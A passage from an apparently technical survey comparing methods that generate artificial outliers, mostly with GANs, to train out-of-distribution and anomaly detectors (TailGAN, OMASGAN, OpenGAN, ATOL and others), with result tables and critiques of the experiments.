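| Data (half the classes) | Ordinary training | BoundaryGAN | GEN | UQGAN | UQGAN with dropout |
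|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 68.7% | 77.4% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 61.5% | 60.0% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 95.0% |

The generated outliers matter, because UQGAN's classifier scored only 72.5% on CIFAR-10 when it trained without them. But GEN did almost as well as the full UQGAN on CIFAR-10 and better on TinyImageNet. This suggests that much of the gain over BoundaryGAN comes from working with codes, and less from surrounding each class, although GEN's classifier also uses a different loss.

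The version with dropout averages 50 predictions, each with a random half of the network's units switched off. On TinyImageNet, dropout without generated outliers scored 63.4%, so neither part alone accounts for the 95.0%.

These averages also depend mostly on outside datasets. In the CIFAR-10 test, only about 8% of the outliers came from the unseen CIFAR-10 classes. Oberdiek and colleagues found that UQGAN did slightly worse than the other GAN methods on the unseen classes of CIFAR-100.

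### Finding the edge without class labels

In anomaly detection, the training set is usually just a collection of normal inputs. There are no classes, so a generator can't use a classifier's uncertainty to find the edge. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, look instead for places where the density is low but the data are still close. They first train a GAN that also estimates the density $p_g$ of normal inputs. A second generator $T$ then minimises the average over a batch of

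$$w_1\,p_g(T(z_i))+w_2\min_j\|T(z_i)-x_j\|+w_3\,p_g(T(z_i))\log p_g(T(z_i))+\frac{w_4}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{\|T(z_i)-T(z_j)\|^2}$$

where $N$ is the batch size and the $w$s are weights. The first term pushes samples away from dense regions, and the second keeps each sample near its closest training input. This explicit distance gives TailGAN a pull towards the data that BoundaryGAN gets only from an imperfect discriminator.

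The third term is meant to increase the samples' entropy, but it uses the density of the normal data at each sample, not the density of $T$'s own samples. It can therefore have the same value for a varied batch as for copies of one image. Only the last term, the scattering term, compares samples with each other. It uses the squared distance between two random vectors divided by the squared distance between their outputs. If the vectors are 2 apart and their outputs are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.25. If the outputs are only 0.1 apart, it is 400. The term strongly discourages copies, but it doesn't measure whether the samples cover the whole edge.

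When TailGAN trained on CIFAR-10, the distance term averaged 218 on CIFAR-10 images and 516 on CIFAR-100 images. On baggage X-rays, it averaged 319 for normal bags and 741 for abnormal ones. These are large differences, but averages don't give a detection rate, because the distances of individual images may overlap.

Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *OMASGAN*, remove the need for a density estimate. Their edge generator $B$ starts from an ordinary GAN's generator $G$ and minimises

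$$-m(B,G)+\mu\,d(B,G)+\nu\,s(B)$$

Here $m$ is a divergence between the two generators' samples, estimated by a discriminator; $d$ is the distance to the nearest of $G$'s samples; and $s$ is a scattering term without the squares. They then retrain the ordinary generator to avoid the edge samples and train a final discriminator to separate those samples from normal data.

OMASGAN was tested with one class as the anomaly and all the others as normal, so the normal data formed several separate clusters. Its average AUROC was 85% on MNIST, at least 24 points above the methods it was compared with, and 71% on CIFAR-10, at least 7 points above them. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary GAN scored 57%, the retrained one 64%, and the full method 71%. The edge samples therefore seem useful, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the scattering term. Results also differed by about 5 points between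 random seeds, which is close to the 7-point lead on CIFAR-10.

Dionelis and colleagues write that the scattering term eliminates mode collapse. Their mathematical argument shows that the edge generator's loss has a minimum, but not that the samples at that minimum surround the data. The direct evidence for coverage is a plot of synthetic points.

When only one CIFAR-10 class was normal, OMASGAN's AUROC was also 85%. GOAD, which learns to recognise geometric transformations of the normal images instead of generating edge samples, did slightly better.

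### Generating outliers for text

A dialogue system sorts each request by its intent, such as translating a word or finding a phone. Some requests it doesn't support closely resemble ones it does. For example, a user may ask a phone without Bluetooth to turn Bluetooth on. Generating such requests with BoundaryGAN is difficult because text consists of separate words, which a gradient can't change slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly darker.

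In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) generate continuous codes instead of words. They train an autoencoder to turn a request into a code and back, adding some noise to the code so that nearby codes decode to sensible text. A Wasserstein GAN learns to produce codes that resemble those of real requests. A helper classifier predicts the intent of the decoded text, and the generator also learns to maximise the entropy of this prediction. The decoded text should then resemble a real request but have no recognisable intent.

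The entropy gradient must still pass through the decoder's choice of words. Zheng and colleagues replace each word with a "soft" token, an average of all word vectors weighted by the decoder's probabilities. If the decoder gives "French" a probability of 0.7 and "Spanish" 0.3, the classifier receives 0.7 times the vector for "French" plus 0.3 times the vector for "Spanish". This average changes smoothly with the code. During training, they sharpen the probabilities until each average is close to a single word's vector.

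The helper classifier learns only from reconstructions of real requests, so the generated samples don't make it uncertain in the regions where they fall. This avoids the self-reinforcing imbalance in BoundaryGAN. But the method has no term that spreads the samples out, so any coverage has to come from the GAN's imitation of the real codes.

The final intent classifier trains on the generated requests with an entropy term, which is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence $KL(P\,\|\,U)$. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten runs. The Chinese data come from Samsung's Bixby assistant and cover 1,310 intents, 310 of which are held out as outliers.

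| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Random word changes | Generated requests | Generated requests, using unlabelled messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported English requests | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Chinese requests with held-out intents | 72.7% | 73.2% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Chinese chit-chat and nonsense | 88.4% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

Generated requests helped most with chit-chat and nonsense, but changing words at random in real requests gave most of that gain. The generated requests added only about one point on the held-out intents, which most resemble the known ones and are the outliers the generator was supposed to imitate. Some of the generated text was also poor, such as "Please obtain French".

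When Zheng and colleagues estimated the gradient from sampled words instead of using soft tokens, the AUROC on English requests fell from 95.4% to 93.9%.

Zheng and colleagues improved the results further by training the autoencoder and discriminator on unlabelled user messages, which included both supported and unsupported requests. When they used the same messages directly as outliers, the AUROC on held-out intents fell to 33.7%, presumably because many of the messages were requests the system should accept.

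## Generated outliers that are really in-distribution

Generated outliers, like the raw user messages in the dialogue experiment, can include inputs that the classifier should accept. A mistaken outlier is a generated sample that looks like in-distribution data but is used as an outlier in training. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows an example that looks like a horse, which is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

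### How known data get into the training outliers

A GAN's discriminator trains the generator to produce samples that resemble the data. Methods such as BoundaryGAN also push the samples away from the data, while others generate freely and then select the samples that look most like outliers. In both cases, the model used to judge the samples was trained only on known data. A classifier trained on horses may be as uncertain about a badly generated horse as about an animal it has never seen, so its uncertainty can't be used to distinguish them. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that better generator training or better selection can remove in-distribution samples from the generated outliers. They found the problem was worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes.

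Real outliers can also overlap with the in-distribution data, but they often come with class labels that make the overlap easier to find. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for outlier detectors, drew its training outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 of those classes because they were too closely related to the CIFAR classes. It provides no training outliers for the full 1,000-class ImageNet because images without overlap are hard to find. Some benchmarks include overlap on purpose. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one in which the auxiliary dataset contains some in-distribution images that the method must separate from the outliers.

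Better generators can still produce in-distribution objects when asked for outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* uses a diffusion model to replace objects in street photographs with unusual ones, such as a penguin in place of a car. Sometimes the model draws another car instead. A second model, which can recognise objects from their names, therefore classifies each edited region as "penguin" or "car". If it chooses "car", the method restores the original image. This left 11% fewer outliers than attempted edits. The check found 1,307 redrawn cars. Restoring them raised the detector's average precision on cars, which combines how many it finds with how often it is right, from 51.0% to 54.7%.

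Generating features instead of images doesn't avoid the problem either. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that artificial outliers in a feature space may overlap with normal data if that space separates the two poorly. Its method aims to generate outliers far enough from the data to be separable, but close enough that detecting them isn't trivial.

Outliers can also resemble known data to varying degrees. Lei, Ji and Liu (2024), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that ordinary classifiers give outliers higher logits for some known classes than for others. They take this as a sign that outliers contain weak versions of known features. For example, a car's headlights can look like a cat's eyes. The uniform-target loss trains the classifier to ignore such features, even though it needs them to recognise cats.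 Their alternative evens out only the logits of the classes whose features an outlier contains, and they report that it also works when the outlier set includes in-distribution images.

### The effect on confidence

The formula for an ideal classifier shows how much a mistaken outlier lowers confidence. Let $r$ be the density of generated samples at a point divided by the density of the data there. With a beta of 1 and an unambiguous label, confidence is

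$$\frac{1}{1+r}+\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}$$

With ten classes, confidence is 1 where there are no generated samples, 0.70 where generated samples are half as dense as the data, and 0.55 where they are equally dense.

An ideal classifier still loses no accuracy with the uniform target, but it can lose accuracy with an extra class for outliers. Wherever $r$ exceeds 1, the extra class has the highest probability, so the classifier labels real data there as unknown.

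Lower confidence doesn't necessarily harm detection. Suppose $r$ is the same everywhere on the data, and an input would have had confidence $m$ without the mistaken outliers. Its new confidence is

$$\frac{m+r/K}{1+r}$$

This rises with $m$, so the in-distribution inputs stay in the same order. Outliers like the correctly generated ones still get a confidence of $1/K$, below that of any input the classifier can label clearly. The AUROC and FPR95 therefore don't change, although a threshold chosen before the confidence fell would now reject too many in-distribution inputs. But the margin between in-distribution inputs and outliers shrinks. If the network extrapolates a confidence of 0.60 to an unfamiliar kind of outlier, that outlier ranks below data at 0.70 but above data at 0.55.

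Detection suffers more when confidence falls unevenly across classes. Suppose half of all generated samples are mistaken outliers, the ten classes are equally common, and the test outliers all have a confidence of 0.40. If the mistaken outliers cover the data evenly, $r$ is 0.5 and every in-distribution input has a confidence of 0.70, so the AUROC is 100% and the FPR95 is zero. If the mistaken outliers are all horses, $r$ is 5 for horses and their confidence drops to 0.25, while the other nine classes stay at 1. The horses rank below every outlier, so the AUROC is 90%. To accept 95% of the data, the detector must accept some horses, which requires a threshold of 0.25 or lower. It then accepts every outlier, so the FPR95 is 100%.

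If the generator has partial mode collapse, the in-distribution samples it produces as outliers are likely to be concentrated in a few parts of the distribution. Even if it covers all the classes, the classifier's confidence can fall unevenly, because the same number of these samples lowers confidence more on a rare kind of horse than on a common one.

### The contamination test

Zheng and colleagues mixed real in-distribution images into the real outliers used to train a CIFAR-100 classifier. As the in-distribution share rose from zero to 75%, FPR95 rose from 35.70% to 64.21%.

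An ideal classifier would have performed better. If the added images were a random sample of the data and beta was 1, $r$ would be 0.75 everywhere. The classifier's confidence would then fall evenly to about 0.58, leaving the ranking unchanged. A real network may memorise which images have the uniform target, so its confidence may fall by different amounts on similar images.

Contamination also reduces training on true outliers. At 75% contamination, only a quarter of the outlier loss comes from them, which is like training on them with a quarter of the original beta. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a small beta made detection much worse, so part of the rise from 35.70% to 64.21% may come from too little training on true outliers. To separate the two effects, one could remove the same share of outliers without replacing them and lower beta to match.

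Even heavily contaminated outliers seem to have been better than none. Elsewhere in the paper, CIFAR-100 classifiers trained without outliers had average FPR95s of 78.4% when scored by confidence and 71.3% when scored by the largest logit.

The test used real images in place of generated ones, which may exaggerate the harm. A generated horse usually has small flaws that a real photograph lacks. If the network learns to recognise those flaws, it can make uniform predictions on generated horses and stay confident on real ones. But then it has learned to detect generated images, which helps little with real outliers.

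### Using the generator before it has learned the data

One way to avoid generating outliers that are really in-distribution is to take samples from early in the generator's training. *G2D* (Pourreza, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2020) does this for anomaly detection. It trains a GAN on the normal images and saves the generator after each pass through the data. Some of the saved generators then produce the outliers used to train a separate classifier to tell normal images from abnormal ones.

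Pourreza and colleagues describe three stages. The first generators produce something close to noise. Later ones make images with roughly the right texture but the wrong content, which they regard as the edge of the data. The last ones reproduce normal images. Samples from the first two stages serve as outliers, and samples from the third could enlarge a small set of normal images.

An untrained generator would almost never produce an in-distribution image by mistake, because nearly every possible image is abnormal. But Pourreza and colleagues argue that the classifier learns little from such a generator's samples, since they don't resemble real images and lie far from the boundary the classifier has to learn.

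To find the stages without real outliers, they measure how much the generator's loss $L$ falls over the next five passes:

$$\Delta_i=L_i-L_{i+5}$$

A large fall in the loss indicates the first stage, a moderate fall the second and almost no fall the third. If the loss after 5, 10, 15 and 20 passes is 40, 20, 14 and 13.8, the successive falls are 20, 6 and 0.2. With suitable thresholds, the generators saved after 5 and 10 passes would supply outliers, and the one saved after 15 would not. The rule requires a loss that falls as the images improve. An ordinary GAN's loss may not do this, so Pourreza and colleagues use a Wasserstein GAN.

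The rule still uses a single average for each generator. A generator may learn to draw a 1 before it can draw an 8, so some of its samples could be normal while others are still abnormal. A flat loss could also mean that training has stalled rather than finished. Each threshold should be much smaller than the one before, but the rule doesn't include specific values.

On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, the normal images came from one, three or five categories, and half the test images were outliers. G2D's AUROCs were 95.7%, 95.1% and 93.9%, which were 0.9 to 1.6 points above the next best method. Another GAN-based method had a higher F-measure in all three tests. On surveillance video of pedestrians, G2D's error rate was 11% at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, compared with 9% for the best method. None of these tests compares outliers from different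 stages, so they don't show how much the choice of stage matters.

### Choosing a checkpoint with real outliers

The discriminator could also serve as a detector, since it learns to separate the data from everything the generator produces. According to *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the discriminator at first only has to reject near-random images, and its border moves closer to the data as the generated images improve. But if the generator matches the data, every generated sample is an in-distribution sample labeled as an outlier, and the discriminator can no longer detect anything.

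Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, accept that the discriminator will get worse during training, so they save it throughout and keep the version that best separates known data from a validation set of real outliers. One variant, OpenGAN-0, uses real outliers only to choose this version.

They also tried choosing a version without real outliers, but neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error worked. Over 50 passes through the data on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they found no correlation between how well each version separated real images from generated ones and how well it separated known classes from unknown ones.

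The generated images are a poor validation set because they are too easy to recognise as generated. Many of the generated digits clearly belonged to known classes, yet the discriminator gave them a low probability of being real. It must have relied on something other than which digit the image showed, such as small flaws in the generated images. Rejecting these images is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator would reject a real photograph of an unfamiliar object. Kong and Ramanan's finding also supports the suspicion that contamination with real images differs from contamination with generated ones.

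The choice of real outliers can matter too. The table gives AUROCs for OpenGAN-0 applied directly to pixels, with the 200 classes of TinyImageNet as the known data. Cityscapes is a set of street photographs.

| Outliers used to choose the checkpoint | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on SVHN | Tested on MNIST | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
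| MNIST | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 91.1% |
| Cityscapes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 99.9% |

Most combinations worked very well, but a checkpoint chosen with CIFAR-10 images was barely better than chance on handwritten digits. The method was more reliable when the GAN generated an existing classifier's features instead of pixels, with an average AUROC of 98.4% and a lowest of 93.4% across combinations. A classifier trained on the same features to separate known data from the real outliers averaged only 91.8%. So a small set of real outliers may be more useful for choosing a detector than for training one.

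All of these outliers come from outside datasets that differ considerably from TinyImageNet. In a harder test, the detector had to find pixels in street photographs that belonged to kinds of object outside the listed classes, and Kong and Ramanan used ten images to choose the checkpoint. OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 70.9% on features and 54.9% on pixels, while plain confidence thresholding had 72.1%. The feature version reached 88.5% only when it was also trained on real outlier pixels.

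Kong and Ramanan warn that a biased validation set could badly damage detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* also lists OpenGAN among methods tuned on test samples, which can make results look too good. The benchmark chooses settings and checkpoints using validation outliers from classes that don't appear among the test outliers. The paper also reports that OpenGAN has not yet worked on the full ImageNet. OpenGAN greatly reduces the number of real outliers needed, but it still needs a few that represent what the detector will encounter.

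### Turning unreliable samples into a second task

Zheng and colleagues' method, Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning (ATOL), doesn't require generated outliers to look different from the real data. The generator produces both artificial known data and artificial outliers, and the classifier learns to separate them. Further training makes the classifier treat the artificial known data like the real data, so that what it learned about the artificial outliers carries over to real data.

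The separation starts with the random vectors that go into the generator. Zheng and colleagues place one Gaussian cluster for each class in this input space, with its centre at a random corner of a large cube. If $M(z)$ is the combined density of the clusters at vector $z$, a threshold $\tau$ divides the space into two regions:

$$Z_{\text{in}}=\{z:M(z)>\tau\},\qquad Z_{\text{out}}=\{z:M(z)\le\tau\}$$

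Vectors drawn from the clusters that lie in $Z_{\text{in}}$ become artificial known data, labelled by cluster. Vectors drawn uniformly from a box but outside the clusters become artificial outliers.

The clusters are far apart. On CIFAR-10, each centre has 64 coordinates, each either 5 or −5, and each cluster has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. Two centres are therefore typically about 57 apart, while most points lie about 2.5 from their own centre. The clusters are also artificial, so nobody has to fit them to the real data.

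Two separate regions of vectors could still produce the same images, because a generator can map distant vectors to one output. ATOL therefore adjusts the generator so that distances between images follow distances between vectors. Let $d$ be the distance between two random vectors minus the average such distance, and $d'$ the same quantity for the two images. The generator minimises the negative correlation

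$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[d\,d']}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d'^2]}}$$

The published formula omits the squares in the denominator, which must be a slip because the average of $d$ is zero by definition. If three pairs of vectors are 1, 2 and 3 apart and their images are 10, 20 and 30 apart, the loss is at its minimum of −1. If the image distances are 30, 20 and 10 instead, the loss is at its maximum of 1.

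If the generator preserved every distance, separate regions would always give separate images. A high correlation between distances doesn't guarantee this, since a few distant vectors could still share an image. Training also rarely compares nearby vectors. In 64 dimensions, the distance between two uniform draws from a box has a standard deviation of about 7% of its mean, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart.

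The classifier then trains on four losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[-\log P(y\mid x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log P(\hat y\mid\hat x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[KL(U\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\hat x))]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_{\text{align}}]$$

The first is ordinary classification of real images. The second and third form the artificial task, in which the classifier labels the artificial known data and gives uniform predictions on the artificial outliers. The last makes the features of artificial known data resemble those of real images with the same label. For an artificial image $\hat x$ with label $\hat y$, it is

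$$\ell_{\text{align}}=-\log\left[\frac{1}{|N_{\hat y}|}\sum_{x\in N_{\hat y}}\frac{e^{\phi(\hat x)\cdot\phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'\in N}e^{\phi(\hat x)\cdot\phi(x')}}\right]$$

Here $\phi$ gives the classifier's features, $N$ is a batch of real images, and $N_{\hat y}$ contains those with label $\hat y$. Suppose the batch has one cat and one dog, and the features of an artificial "cat" have a dot product of 2 with the real cat's features and 1 with the dog's. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training changes the dot products to 4 and 0, the loss falls to 0.02. The artificial "cat" does not have to look like a cat, because only its features have to match the real cat's.

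### What the proposition guarantees

Zheng and colleagues call artificial outliers reliable if their features lie outside the region occupied by the features of real data. They prove that the outliers are reliable under three conditions. The artificial known data and artificial outliers must not overlap, the classifier must solve the artificial task almost perfectly, and the features of the artificial known data must follow approximately the same distribution as those of real data.

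If the classifier separates the artificial known data from the artificial outliers, their features occupy different regions. Real data with the same features as the artificial known data therefore also lie outside the region of the artificial outliers.

However, the proposition does not make an in-distribution sample a good outlier. Suppose the generator regularly produced exact copies of real horse images as artificial outliers. Identical images have identical features, so the three conditions could not all hold. In practice, the uniform-target loss and the alignment loss would conflict. Near-copies are less of a problem, since a small flaw may be enough for the network to separate them from real images.

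The conditions also hold only approximately in practice. Two feature distributions can match closely overall and still differ on rare real images, which might then fall among the artificial outliers. And the proposition covers only the outliers used in training, so it doesn't show that outliers the classifier encounters in use will have similar features.

### ATOL without some of its parts

The table shows how detection changed when Zheng and colleagues removed one component at a time. All versions score inputs by their largest logit, and the figures are averages over six outside datasets.

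| Version | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the threshold between regions | 87.64% | 59.32% | 92.90% | 51.34% |
| Without distance preservation | 41.13% | 90.38% | 82.80% | 73.95% |
| Without alignment | 22.29% | 94.08% | 74.20% | 80.56% |
| Complete | 14.54% | 97.01% | 55.06% | 87.26% |

The first row is puzzling because, with the published settings, the clusters fill so little of the box that a uniform draw would almost never land in one, with or without the threshold. The variant probably made the regions overlap in some other way. It still shows how badly training goes when the classifier receives contradictory targets for similar images.

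Distance preservation and alignment both helped considerably. Alignment lowered the FPR95 by 19 points on CIFAR-100 and by 8 on CIFAR-10. Class labels also matter, since drawing all the artificial known data from one cluster and labelling them at random raised the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 14.62% to 21.72%. Using 256 outliers per batch instead of 64 lowered the FPR95 from 19.60% to 14.21%.

These differences look too large to be chance, but the evidence on how much results vary between runs is weaker than it seems. Zheng and colleagues report five CIFAR-10 runs with different random seeds, and two of them match, almost digit for digit, results listed elsewhere in the paper for a different classifier and a different generator. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95s of the five runs range from 55.06% to 55.63%. They also chose ATOL's settings by detection performance on validation datasets, so ATOL, like OpenGAN,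 relied on some outliers for tuning.

### Whether outliers need to be realistic

One test replaced the trained generator with one whose weights were random. This generator had not been trained on real images, although ATOL still adjusted it to preserve distances. The table compares its FPR95 with that of trained generators. StyleGAN and BigGAN are later GANs that make better images than DCGAN.

| Generator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
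|---|---|---|
| DCGAN with random weights | 20.78% | 65.69% |
| Trained DCGAN | 14.66% | 55.52% |
| StyleGAN | 13.65% | 42.62% |
| BigGAN | 8.61% | 36.72% |

With the same scoring rule, a classifier trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 33.5% on CIFAR-10 and 71.3% on CIFAR-100. The random generator therefore achieved about two thirds of the trained DCGAN's improvement on CIFAR-10 and about a third on CIFAR-100. So realistic images helped, but a good part of the improvement was possible without them.

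This conflicts with Pourreza and colleagues' argument that a classifier learns little from random samples, and with Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, in which noisy images failed because the network memorised the noise. A likely reason is that ATOL's artificial known data come from the same generator as its outliers. Noise or drawing flaws appear in both, so the network can't use them to tell the two apart and has to learn finer differences, which the alignment loss then connects with real images. If this explanation is right, it matters more that the artificial data and outliers share the same flaws than that either looks real.

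The random generator's result may not extend to near outliers. The six test sets contain house numbers, textures and scenes, most of which differ a lot from the CIFAR classes. An animal from a new class shares its texture and background with known animals, and training on random images may not help a network distinguish it from them.

The gains from better generators are also narrower than the averages suggest. On CIFAR-100, replacing DCGAN with BigGAN lowered the FPR95 from 51.85% to 7.80% on a resized version of LSUN and from 55.80% to 9.60% on iSUN, another set of scenes. These two datasets account for about four fifths of the total improvement. *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes the resized LSUN images because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. On a cropped version of LSUN, BigGAN raised the FPR95 from 13.45% to 43.95%.

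Better generators also tend to produce more varied images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism. Zheng and colleagues themselves link ATOL's performance to the diversity of its samples, though the method does nothing to encourage diversity.

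## How GAN outliers compare with real and diffusion-made ones

Most results so far come from papers that each test their own generator on their own classifier. Two papers allow a more direct comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GAN outliers and real outliers on the same network, and Zheng and colleagues compared five earlier generator-based methods with ATOL, which trains on both artificial known data and artificial outliers.

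### GAN training followed by real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues compared three versions of a wide residual network, a type of convolutional classifier. The first was trained in the ordinary way. The second was trained alongside a GAN, in the untuned BoundaryGAN run mentioned earlier. They made the third by training the second further on real outliers.

In the table, "false alarms" are in-distribution images that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. The tests had one outlier for every five in-distribution images, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

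| Data | Measure | Ordinary training | BoundaryGAN | BoundaryGAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUPR | 51.1% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarms | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR | 27.4% | 33.0% | 44.7% |

Training on GAN outliers raised the AUROC by about two points on each dataset, but the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 also rose. That rate depends on the outliers that are hardest to catch, so GAN training seems to have separated the easier outliers better and the hardest ones slightly worse. Real outliers improved every figure by much more than GAN outliers did.

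In their main experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on real outliers without a GAN, which the last column doesn't show. The AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The classifiers weren't identical to those in the table, but these results are at least as good as those in the last column, so the GAN stage probably added little.

Hendrycks and colleagues left larger images and text out of the GAN comparison because a DCGAN can't generate them reliably. Real outliers also improved detection on these data, raising the AUROC from 64.9% to 92.2% on TinyImageNet and from 82.7% to 97.7% on a collection of newsgroup posts.

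### Choosing the real outliers

The outliers for the small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel web pictures. Those for TinyImageNet and a set of scene photographs came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, minus the images in the standard 1,000-class version. The text classifiers used Wikipedia sentences as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues chose beta with separate validation outliers.

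The collection of real outliers excludes every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but it still contains other photographs of cats and trucks. Some of the outliers therefore very probably belonged to the classes the classifier was learning. These images should do little harm because the collection is so varied. If they made up 1% of the outliers and covered the data evenly, an ideal ten-class classifier with a beta of 1 would still have a confidence of 0.99 on clear images.

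The experiments also suggest that outliers near the data are useful, but that a generator producing only those would lose some of the benefit of varied real outliers. With text, making the outliers more similar to the data improved detection considerably, because otherwise the network could tell them apart by superficial cues. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test outliers and became slightly worse on noise. A classifier of house numbers also got better at detecting emojis after training on ordinary photographs, which resemble neither house numbers nor emojis.

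80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available, so new work needs a substitute. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, OpenImages worked about as well as Tiny Images on CIFAR-100 but less well on CIFAR-10. For text, the exact source of outliers mattered little. On movie reviews, Hendrycks and colleagues got an AUROC of 90.1% with Project Gutenberg books as outliers and 89.3% with Wikipedia.

### The common re-test

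Zheng and colleagues compared their own method, ATOL, with BoundaryGAN, ConfGAN, G2D, ManifoldGAN and CMG. ManifoldGAN is their name for Vernekar and colleagues' method of altering training images. CMG generates outliers by mixing classes. Every method used the same wide residual network and a DCGAN generator on the CIFAR datasets, and a ResNet-50 and BigGAN on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 averaged over six outside datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet, with in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so these figures are not comparable with the false-alarm rates above.

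| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by confidence | 50.03% | 78.44% | 75.22% |
| Ordinary, scored by largest logit | 33.52% | 71.27% | 71.53% |
| BoundaryGAN | 55.60% | 76.72% | 85.48% |
| ConfGAN | 31.57% | 74.86% | 74.88% |
| ManifoldGAN | 26.68% | 73.54% | 72.50% |
| G2D | 31.83% | 70.73% | 74.93% |
| CMG | 39.83% | 79.60% | 72.95% |
| ATOL | 14.66% | 55.22% | 51.80% |
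| Outlier exposure | 10.76% | 39.49% | 73.80% |

The first two rows come from the same classifiers. Scoring them by the largest logit instead of the largest probability lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by more than 16 points. ATOL's figures use the largest logit, but the paper doesn't specify which score the five older methods used. If they used the largest probability, ConfGAN lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 50.03% to 31.57%. If they used the largest logit, ConfGAN lowered it by only two points and did worse than the ordinary classifier on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, none of the five beat the ordinary classifier scored by its largest logit.

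When scored by confidence, ATOL had an FPR95 of 15.67% on CIFAR-10, 57.27% on CIFAR-100 and 54.79% on ImageNet, still far below every older method.

BoundaryGAN's poor average on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the house-number test set, where it accepted 86.15% of images, compared with 49.45% for ordinary training scored by confidence. Over the other five test sets, the two methods' averages are almost equal, at about 49.5% and 50.1%.

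Zheng and colleagues ran all the methods themselves and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully as ATOL, so the older ones may not have performed at their best. They must also have changed some methods to fit the common design. For example, Vernekar and colleagues' original method relies on an autoencoder, but the re-test used a GAN.

BoundaryGAN brought little benefit in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Oberdiek and colleagues, and the results in *BOOD* are worse. On CIFAR-100, GAN training raised FPR95 from 80.15% to 87.36% and lowered classification accuracy from 79.04% to 70.12%. Lee and colleagues had found almost no change in accuracy, so the large loss suggests that this run went badly. Even so, the method is hard to recommend when other groups so easily get poor results with it.

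### ATOL and real outliers

Outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers, beat the standard version of ATOL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When ATOL used BigGAN instead of DCGAN, it beat outlier exposure by two to three points on both. But on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure still did much better on photographs of places, wrongly accepting 43.25% of them compared with 66.90% for ATOL. Which source of outliers looks better therefore depends partly on the test sets.

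On ImageNet, ATOL beats outlier exposure by 22 points. But outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers, had a higher FPR95 there than an ordinarily trained classifier scored by its largest logit. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the real outliers and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The comparison shows that generated images can beat a poor set of real outliers, but it doesn't test them against a set without this overlap.

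ATOL's gains also shrink on near outliers. When trained on CIFAR-10, it wrongly accepted 42.80% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 49.22% for KNN, a detector that uses no generated outliers and measures the distance from an input's features to nearby training features.

### Ordinary classifiers as a baseline

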